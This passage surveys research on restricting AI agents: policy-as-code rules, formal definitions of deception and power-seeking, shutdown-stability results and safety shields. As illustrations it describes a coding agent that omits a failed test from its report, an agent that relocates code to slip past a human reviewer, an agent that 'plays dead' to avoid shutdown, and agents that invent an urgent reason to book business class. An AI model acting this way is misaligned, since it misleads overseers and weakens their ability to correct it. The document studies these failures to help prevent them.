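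One of the three benchmarks is MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with electronic medical records. It had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to draft one with 88 rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated this policy automatically:

1. A program lists the agent's tools and their arguments, which fixes the vocabulary for the rules.
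2. A language model reads this list, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, a programming language for access rules.
3. A conventional checker looks for syntax errors, tools that don't exist, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. Another language model compares the draft with the original wording, and the first model revises it.
5. When the agent runs, a separate program checks each tool call against the finished rules.

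Cedar has no memory of earlier steps, so additional code supplies facts such as whether the user has confirmed an entry.

Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded runs. Among runs that had already passed Hong and colleagues' handwritten guardrails, the new rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage but do not say exactly how many of the 88 rules they cover. They compare their result with 23 hand-coded rules, but Hong and colleagues count 34 as enforceable in the current version of their paper. The rule files from Mondl and colleagues cite 17 of the written policy's 56 bullet points, some of which contain several rules.

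The high block rate could also mean that the rules block too much. Across all conditions, they stopped 352 of the 358 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, and most of those runs were ordinary tasks. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. The agent in a recorded run can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, as a live agent could. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

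They left out rules that would have required judging the agent's own text, including the rules against helping to re-identify patients, filling in details the user had not given, and claiming to have completed a task without checking.

The rules that were translated into code required decisions that the written policy had not made. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. The code looks for words such as "rush" and "asap" to determine whether a user asked for urgent treatment. Another rule allows access to records only if the stated purpose is "patient care", but the agent enters the purpose itself, and the rule does not check whether it is true.

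Rules can also conflict in practice without formally contradicting each other. One Cedar rule forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Another, which Mondl and colleagues copied from the benchmark's server code, forbids any priority except "stat", meaning immediately. Together they block every order marked as routine. A "stat" order can still pass if the user asked for urgency, so the rules do not formally contradict each other.

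Language models can now turn written rules into valid code fairly easily. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 rules that the researchers had already judged enforceable by an operating system, and only two needed a second attempt. It is harder to establish whether the code means the same as the original text. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. A complete check would show that the text and the code agree on every decision in every situation, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Designers therefore still face the specification problem, but on a smaller scale, because they have to decide what "urgent" or "needed" means only for the actions they want to forbid.

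### Why prohibitions can be easier to write than a reward

Designers who set a transfer cap only need to choose a limit and make sure the gate receives the right amount, recipient and date. They don't have to weigh outcomes against each other, and the same is true of the rule that the cleaning robot must always do the bedroom and kitchen.

Prohibitions are also easier to check, because a single run can show that a rule is wrong. Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce all their rules, so designers can write and test each rule separately. Prohibitions that are reasonable separately can still block too much in combination, as the two rules about urgent orders do. But adding a prohibition never permits a run that the existing ones forbid, whereas changing one term of a reward can alter the ranking of unrelated policies.

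Prohibitions cannot replace the reward, however, because an assistant that never does anything obeys all three of Ray's rules. A short list of prohibitions may also need long definitions. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way the program could send a message. Such a definition is manageable for an assistant with a dozen fixed tools, but much harder to write for one with a web browser and a command line. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 5 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

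## Whether deceptive and power-seeking policies can be singled out

A program can easily check whether an agent stays within a daily cap on transfers, but deceptive and power-seeking policies, which most worry alignment researchers, are harder to recognise. A deceptive policy causes others to hold false beliefs because this serves its ends. A power-seeking policy gains or keeps control over future outcomes beyond what its task needs. Researchers have formally defined both, but applying the definitions takes information that a record of the agent's actions does not contain.

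### Deception in causal games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, agents' decisions and their payoffs affect one another. All its terms refer to behaviour:

- Belief: an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false.
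- Intention: an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. If the outcome were certain anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- Deception: a signaller deceives a target about a statement if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the signaller does not believe it.

In one of their examples, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack. It gets another point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

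The army does best to defend every time. The enemy then can't tell weak armies from strong ones, and since nine in ten are strong, it doesn't attack. The enemy would attack an army that retreated, so a weak army gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating.

When the army is weak, its policy meets the definition of deception. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong army and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army defends in order to prevent an attack, because if the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. The army does not believe that it is strong, in the sense defined above, because it would defend whatever it observed about its strength.

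Now suppose that a weak army gets its extra point for defending instead of retreating. It still defends, the enemy still holds back, and the enemy's belief is still false. But this army would defend even if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it is not deceiving anyone. Everything that happens in the two runs is the same, including the army's hidden weakness. The only difference is what the army would have done if the enemy had been certain not to attack.

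Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception. The program needs a model of the game, the policies of both sides, the statement in question and an alternative policy for comparison. It goes through every possible setting of the chance events. The war game has two settings, but a situation with thirty independent yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the check might become intractable in realistic problems.

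Nobody has such a causal model for a language model and its users, so some researchers hope to detect deception from what happens inside the network. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can yet measure how well such a detector works, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The two weak armies, for example, would need different labels for the same behaviour. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the prior question of how a description in terms of intentions relates to the algorithm that a network runs.

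Detecting lies would be a more modest goal than detecting deception, but a lie detector only scores assertions, as the AI company Anthropic points out. A model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, just as a weak army can deceive its enemy without making any statement.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the return that an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards:

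POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and V*(s) is the highest expected return from state s under that reward. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the rest into an amount per step.

Suppose the hospital robot stands at a junction. A dock on the left switches it off permanently. A one-way door on the right leads to two connected rooms, and the robot can stay in either or move between them. Each place has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

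In the dock, the robot collects the same reward R at every later step. These rewards add up to γR/(1 − γ), and the factor (1 − γ)/γ in POWER turns this back into R, so the dock's POWER is the average of R, which is 1/2. In the first room, the robot can collect the larger of two rewards at every later step, so the room's POWER is the average of the larger reward, which is 2/3. A third connected room would raise it to 3/4. With only two rooms, if the robot must return immediately each time it visits the second, the first room's POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

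Turner and colleagues compare actions by the average POWER of the states they lead to. When the door to the second room is unlocked, turning right therefore seeks more power than entering the dock. When the door is locked, the first room's POWER is only 1/2, the same as the dock's, so turning right seeks no extra power. A robot that turns right and stays in the first room follows the same path in both cases, because it never uses the door.

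The result also depends on which rewards designers consider possible. If they consider only a reward of 1 for being in the dock, the dock has a POWER of 1 and the rooms have a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing rewards that differ only in which state gets which value. A reward of 1 for a single place could be assigned to the dock, the first room or the second room, and turning right is optimal in two of these three cases. They prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most rewards make it optimal to keep options open.

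That theorem is about optimal policies and does not establish that trained systems will behave this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses work by Dmitri Gallow, who argues that showing agents will seek power in a problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. The paper suggests that assumptions about the system's architecture may also matter a great deal.

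POWER also doesn't distinguish the power an agent needs for its task from power beyond that. By this measure, a robot that turns right because a patient there is waiting for a parcel counts as seeking as much power as one that turns right to avoid the dock. POWER doesn't measure effects on anyone else either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the claim that they will, but leaves open how seeking power for oneself relates to disempowering others.

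POWER has one practical advantage over the definition of deception, because it depends on the environment and the assumed rewards but not on the agent's reasons. Designers with an accurate model could calculate it in advance, and a gate could then block, on each run, every action that leads to a state with POWER above some limit. But in the robot's case, a limit of 0.6 would block the right turn and leave only the dock.

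### Why a ban may lead to a close substitute

Designers who can't define deception or power-seeking in general may try to forbid the forms they can describe. *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that this will repeatedly fail when a system searches for the best-scoring plan in a domain too rich for designers to describe every harmful option. If they penalise a harmful plan X, the system will tend to choose X′, a similar plan that escapes the penalty.

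The essay imagines programmers who give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing that. It then considers giving them cocaine or a drug not yet on any list, paying people to administer heroin, and advertising heroin. After each patch, the system behaves well until it is capable enough to find the next substitute. Eventually it finds a plan to alter people's brains directly, and by then nobody can correct it.

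Deception takes many forms, so an agent penalized for one can switch to another. Suppose a coding agent would get a rating of 10 if it lied about a failed test, 9 if it left the test out of its report, and 6 if it reported the failure. A penalty of 100 for false statements would make omission the best choice. Every sentence in the report would then be true, but the reader would still believe that the code works.

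These conditions make a harmful substitute likely but don't guarantee one. The same penalty would have been enough if the honest report had been rated 9.5. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, cheating shifted to the third trick when they blocked the other two, but it almost stopped when complete tests removed its advantage.

In the comments on the essay, Paul agrees that a maximiser with added penalties looks doomed, but he expects most reasonable people to explore other designs. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system that maximises an explicitly defined quantity and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. He therefore rejects the premise that the system searches for the best-scoring plan. The reply is that even systems designed to choose what an overseer would approve of will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options.

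Paul's objection is weaker for reinforcement learning in general than for systems that plan towards an explicit goal, because training is itself a search for policies with a high proxy return. In the Beigi experiment, training found the third way to cheat, and this did not require the model to have an explicit goal.

### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Suppose designers forbid deceptive reasoning instead of deceptive acts. They might train a system to abandon any line of thought about misleading people. An argument about "deep deception" says that this may not prevent deception either:

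1. Deceiving the overseers would help the system achieve many of its goals. This is a fact about the task and the overseers, and it remains true whatever thoughts the designers suppress.
2. A capable system has general methods for solving problems, such as restating a problem or finding the cause of a delay, and can combine them in new ways.
3. The safeguard recognises only deceptive thoughts of the kinds it was built or trained to recognise.
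4. As the system becomes more capable, some combination of harmless-looking steps is likely to gain the advantages of deception without triggering the safeguard.

A coding agent's changes to a payment system might take two days to go live because a person reviews them, while its other changes take an hour. The agent has learned to avoid thinking about reviewers, so it treats the delay as a scheduling problem. It finds that the delay depends on which files a change touches, and moves some payment code into another file. The reviewer now wrongly believes that nothing in the payment system has changed, although none of the agent's steps concerned the reviewer and each is an ordinary part of good engineering.

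*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives an example of deception that involves no thinking. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the simulated organisms he was studying replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to detect, they evolved to speed up at random, so some passed the test.

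He solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment and removing any organism that out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because he cared about the replication rate and could measure it directly. The post argues that the same solution would probably not be enough for advanced AI, because people might detect the harm too late to stop it. It also argues that a deployed system has a long time to try different lines of thought. The organisms show that selection can produce deceptive behaviour without deceptive reasoning, but not how often this will happen in a system trained to be honest.

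Some alignment researchers think such training could work better than the argument assumes. A system might come to want to be honest and pursue honesty as intelligently as its other aims. When it restated a problem, it would then check whether the new plan misled anyone, so the safeguard would broaden as the system's other abilities grew. Critics answer that avoiding deception, unlike a concrete goal such as inventing a new material, means avoiding a wide and irregular range of behaviour. Punishing recognisable cases might therefore teach the system to avoid only those cases.

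A similar reply is available for power-seeking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* allows that an agent might be averse to power and so not seek it even when it would be useful. But on the paper's assumptions, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power for its own sake, so designers would have to produce it deliberately.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* accepts that a system with the goal "do not deceive the human" could notice when an innocent-looking plan would mislead someone. But it argues that designers can't reach this goal only by steering the system away from visibly bad goals, because there are more dangerous goals than they can detect. If a learned aversion to deception does generalise, it will be because the designers gave the system the right objective. They would then have solved the problem of specifying what they want, which restricting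 policies was supposed to make less pressing.

Another reply is that the system doesn't need to be able to combine methods freely. Designers can restrict it to a few approved operations or limit how long it searches. But the system uses the same method to find faults in the payment code as it used to get around the reviewer, so restricting search is likely to remove some useful ability.

### When good behaviour survives a change of setting

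Both arguments imply that good behaviour will break down when new options appear. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that it can survive small changes. They study resistance to shutdown rather than power-seeking in general, because by almost any definition an agent that can no longer act has no power. Their model contains "safe states" that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off. Designers can observe whether the agent reaches one.

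One of their results concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. Suppose that every policy with a return within ε of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. If the environment's rewards and transition probabilities change by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of the best still reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead".

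An agent that plays dead enters a state that closely resembles a safe state but has an exit. Suppose a robot's old dock shuts it down for good, and a new dock that looks the same wakes it with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step. The docks behave almost identically at each step, but the robot in the new dock wakes after 1,000 steps on average. If it keeps returning to that dock, it never shuts down for good. Like X′ in the argument about bans, the new dock is a close substitute for the old one. The theorem's assumptions exclude such cases.

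The other result covers agents with fixed policies, including language models. For a language model, the state is a numerical representation of the input text plus some further information, and a small change in that representation can change the model's output probabilities only by a limited amount. Gunter and colleagues use this to bound how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow as inputs move away from those used in testing. The result doesn't require knowing a reward function, but the bound is useful only while inputs remain similar to the tested ones.

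Both results show that some changes of setting are too small to undo good behaviour, but neither shows that a policy close to a known safe policy is safe. The result for near-optimal agents also removes part of the worry about increasing capability, because it covers the best possible policy. But designers must know which reward the agent is pursuing, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn a different objective from the one used in training. Their test also counts an agent as safe if it resists shutdown for a while but shuts down later.

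### What the undecidability argument rules out

A more sweeping objection comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it Harm.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
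3. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes.
4. Harm could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The same proof works with a deceptive act in place of the harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligent system, one far more intelligent than any human, can run any program.

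Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reject this assumption in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The proof shows that no procedure works for all programs, but engineers only need to reason about the particular programs they build. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They argue that designers could build even a very capable AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, though it might still be too complex to predict in practice.

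*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a checkable system by starting from operations with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a program could in principle test all 2^L inputs. The check is therefore decidable but infeasible in practice, since even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ inputs.

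Melo and colleagues' less demanding method is a filter that replaces any output a judge rejects with a harmless one. The filter increases running time, and it makes results less accurate because some replacements will be useless. They say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

The guarantee can fail when a language model runs in a loop as an agent. Each call to the model finishes, but the loop may not, and the judge has only approved individual outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The counter makes the system's properties decidable in principle, but rules out tasks that need more steps.

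A judge that sees only one input and one output cannot tell exactly which outputs are deceptive. In the war game, it could reject the output "defend" whenever the input is "weak". That would stop the bluff, but also stop a weak army that defends because it prefers to.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs because of this loss of capability. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so solving them does not require arbitrary programs. They disagree about how much of a system's usefulness depends on its generality, and undecidability does not settle that question. An agent that can write and run its own code is already quite general, although a time limit ensures that each of its programs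 stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate tests, which would sometimes give wrong answers. Designers who want to miss no violations can accept only programs they have proved safe, but they would then reject many harmless programs.

### Excluding a larger set of policies

Sahbane and colleagues tested such a restriction for deception by training an agent as though its decisions had no effect on the other agent's decision. In the war game, a weak army trained this way learned to retreat, because it could affect only the points for choosing the action that suited its strength. The designers only had to know how one agent's decision could influence the other's and remove that influence from training, without checking for beliefs or intentions.

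The restriction did much more harm in their other game. One agent knows which of three numbers is correct and sends a signal, and the other bets on a number. In one round in ten, the signaller gains more if the bettor chooses a particular wrong number. Without any restriction, the signaller learned to mislead the bettor in those rounds, but the bettor's best policy was still to follow the signal, which was right nine times in ten. When training removed all influence, the signaller had no reason to send any particular signal. The bettor could then do no better than guess, which succeeds one time in three, so it was worse off than with a signaller that sometimes lied.

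Sahbane and colleagues also trained the signaller with a shield that accepted a new policy only if it passed their deception check. The signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield needed the full causal model, the other agent's policy and a safe policy to start from, and it had to check every setting.

Excluding a larger, checkable set of policies is a coherent strategy if designers can show that the set contains every deceptive policy. The set of policies that try to influence the target meets this condition by definition, because a signaller must intentionally cause a target's decision to deceive it. In a real system, designers also need a complete list of the ways one agent can influence the other. If the designers of the war game overlooked that the enemy can count campfires, the army might learn to deceive the enemy by lighting extra ones.

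The strategy excludes teaching, honest persuasion and coordination along with deception. To exclude only deception, designers need a test that distinguishes it from the other three. If that test is reliable, they could also use it to penalise deception in the reward.

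## Building a shield that removes unsafe actions

When a program can check a rule, designers can compute which actions to forbid in each situation from the rule and a model of the environment, instead of working this out by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues described a way to do this for learning agents, and a lot of later work builds on it. Their shield blocks any action that breaks the rule or could leave the agent with no safe way to continue. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

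### From a written rule to a list of safe actions

Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether or not it is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know. The learner has to discover which levels use little energy, while the shield enforces the rules.

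Designers build the shield in five steps:

1. They write the rules as an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. The tank's automaton records whether the valve is open and how recently it changed. It enters an error state if the valve changes too soon or the level leaves the permitted range.
2. They write an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that could. For the tank, it describes how far the level can rise or fall in a second.
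3. A program combines the two into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every turn, the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller loses if the automaton enters its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the game inside the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this until nothing changes.
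5. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

Suppose the valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres. It has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out. The level rises to 95, 97 and then 99, so the valve can close before the level reaches 100. Starting from 94 litres, the level would reach 100. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

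The lower limit follows in the same way. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 1 litre before the valve may open again, but if it closes at 3 litres, the tank could run dry. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can stay closed until the level falls to 1 litre, when it must open. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

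Closing the valve at 3 litres would do no harm if nobody used hot water for the next three seconds. The shield blocks it anyway, because the game treats the environment as an opponent that may always make the worst move.

### Shields before and after the learner

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, like the interlock on the hospital robot, replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A post-posed shield works even with a policy that is no longer learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, designers must also decide what reward to assign to each replaced action, and that choice affects what the agent learns.

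Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield are correct. A run starts in the winning region and every permitted action keeps it there, so it never reaches an error. Each state in the region also has at least one permitted action, so the agent can always act safely.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. Any shield that had to work in all such environments would block the action too. How much the shield blocks therefore depends on the abstraction. If the actual outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would leave at least 1.5 litres, but the shield would still forbid it as long as the abstraction allowed an outflow of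 1 litre per second.

Ordinary convergence results still apply because the shielded problem is still a Markov decision process, whose states now include the state of the shield. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in any such process will find the best policy that the shield allows, provided two conditions hold. First, the learner must be able to observe the shield's state, such as how long ago the valve last moved, unless the environment's state already determines it. Second, if a post-posed shield replaces actions, the way it chooses replacements must not change over time.

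### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order on each of two small grids. One grid measured 9 by 9 squares and contained walls and four bombs, and the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. The other measured 15 by 9 and contained another agent that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the robots without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster.

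Part of the gain in speed came from a change to the learning procedure. The learner could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The learner then updated its estimates for both the rejected and executed actions, making up to four updates in one step. On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. On the smaller grid, a robot trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward.

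In the second task, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The shield's only input was a signal showing on which side, if any, a wall was less than 60 pixels away. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The third task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without any divers. This prevented all violations but did not change the game score. For the water tank, the shield took less than a second to compute. Two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

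These experiments are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning, but weaker evidence of how well shields work with an inaccurate model. The grid shields used exact descriptions of the grids, and the *Seaquest* shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the images on the screen. The researchers built the simulated tank from the same description as its shield. They acknowledge that the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when.

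### Capping the risk of a violation

A shield that excludes every possible violation is little use when every action carries some risk. If a robot's wheels might slip at any moment, the winning region may contain no position near a staircase. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, by Jansen and colleagues, describes probabilistic shields, which cap the risk instead.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield with three settings: a risk limit, a number of steps to look ahead and a margin. The shield allows an action if the probability of a violation within that number of steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, stays below the limit. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within the margin of the safest action's risk.

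The shield applies the limit to each step separately, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent meets ten hazards, spaced further apart than the shield's lookahead, and takes a 4 per cent risk of an accident at each. It never exceeds a limit of 5 per cent, but its chance of at least one accident is about 34 per cent.

How far ahead the shield looks can also determine whether the agent acts safely. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and one that earned more reward but could lead to an accident, then followed that road for 100 steps. With a shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the riskier road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, it took the safe road and had no accidents, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

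To compute such a shield, designers normally need the probability of every transition. Brorholt and colleagues assume that they know only which states can follow which. Their agent counts the transitions it observes as it explores, and every 1,000 episodes a program uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability and recomputes the shield. Suppose the limit on risk is 20 per cent and the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

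A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick any action at random on 5 per cent of training steps. In two of their five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield failed to find better routes. Unlike the original shields, this method cannot guarantee safety during training.

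In the most dangerous environment, the agent earned rewards for visiting points near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99.2 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, even though training penalised violations. The learned robust shield reduced this to 3.9 per cent, and a shield computed from the true probabilities reduced it to 4.5 per cent. But the agent's average reward was 8.27 with the learned shield and 19.86 with the exact one, so lacking the true probabilities reduced reward without reducing safety.

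In a test of aircraft collision avoidance, however, the learned shield made the agent slightly less safe, with 8.3 per cent of episodes unsafe compared with 7.3 per cent without a shield. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and flew it often, so the estimates for that route were precise. The estimates for unexplored routes had wide ranges, which made those routes look more dangerous, so the robust shield kept the agent on the imperfect route.

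### When the rules or the assumptions change

The shields described so far enforce a fixed rule, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, so what it has to avoid keeps changing. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that sees only a small square around itself. On the paper's coarsest grid, that square has 400 cells, and any combination of them could be blocked. Designers can't compute a shield in advance for each of the 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, and computing one from scratch at every step is slow.

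Their program instead computes in advance, for each cell, a shield that keeps the robot out of that cell. When the robot sees several blocked cells, the program combines their shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can trap the robot. For example, one shield may permit a position because the robot can escape to the left, and another because it can escape to the right, but each shield blocks the other's escape route. The program therefore removes such positions, then any from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding those already removed, and so on.

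Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. During the run, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds and was up to five times as fast as recomputing the whole shield. That may still be too slow in practice, because the robot in the model makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

The shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. If a new view leaves the robot no safe action, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one can take over. Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe as long as the obstacles don't move. In some simulations the robot got stuck, so it stayed safe but did not complete the task.

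A different problem arises when the environment does something the designers assumed was impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

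In this system, a monitor checks the assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, the system pauses and a program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. The program then checks whether the rules can still be satisfied. If not, it weakens the rules as well and computes a new shield. In the mine example, it changed the first rule to require the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane.

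Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it failed. An agent with a fixed shield for both rules complied in every training episode but in none of the test episodes. An agent with the repairing shield complied in every test episode and earned a similar test reward (−765, compared with −747 for the fixed shield). A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied fully but scored only −1,018, so learning behind the shield improved the reward.

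In a version of *Seaquest* where oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain depth, the repaired shield always kept the submarine from running out, while the unrepaired shield failed in every test episode. To achieve this, the program dropped some of the requirements to reach divers at certain depths.

"Complied" here means the agent obeyed the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair never makes a rule stricter. The system records each change in readable form but doesn't ask anyone before making it. Stopping the pump when there is methane seems the right choice for the mine. In another conflict, the program might give up the rule that people care about more, so the specification also has to include the designers' priorities.

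### Shields for agents that call tools

A language-model agent's actions include tool calls, such as a command to book a flight, with arguments such as the destination and class of travel. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) build shields for such agents from companies' staff manuals. In their example, an employee must check the distance before booking a trip, may not fly on trips shorter than 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available.

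Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into rules once, in a loop where one copy drafts them, another writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements. A program turns the rules about the order of calls into a game like the tank's, and computes which calls are unsafe at each point and which would bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the calls' arguments. While the agent works, another language model, the labeller, converts the user's request and any free-text replies from tools into facts that the shield can use.

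When the shield blocks a call, it quotes the broken rule and suggests a permitted call. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, up to a fixed number of calls. The suggestions matter because agents often get stuck when a call is blocked without one. In a task where the user wanted business class without an urgent reason, an earlier system called AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason.

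Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in line with the manual on all five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, the shield raised this share in all four areas tested, from 62 to 77 per cent in the best and from 21 to 40 per cent in the worst. The gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points. On this measure the shield did not reduce task completion, because the agents had been failing largely by not following the procedure.

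In a hospital registration test, the agent had to look up a patient's details, including insurance status, and then register the patient with the results. In 68 per cent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, a small Qwen3 model without a shield made a registration that did not match the lookups. The benchmark missed these errors because it did not check the registration's arguments. With the shield, none of the successful runs had this fault.

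To give stronger assurance that the checking is correct, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their rules in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. They prove that the guard's decisions always agree with the formal meaning of the rules. The guard allows a call only if a rule permits it and it meets every requirement that applies. If information needed for the decision is missing, the guard refuses the call. It judges each call on the current facts and the history, and does not search ahead for dead ends as the tank's shield does.

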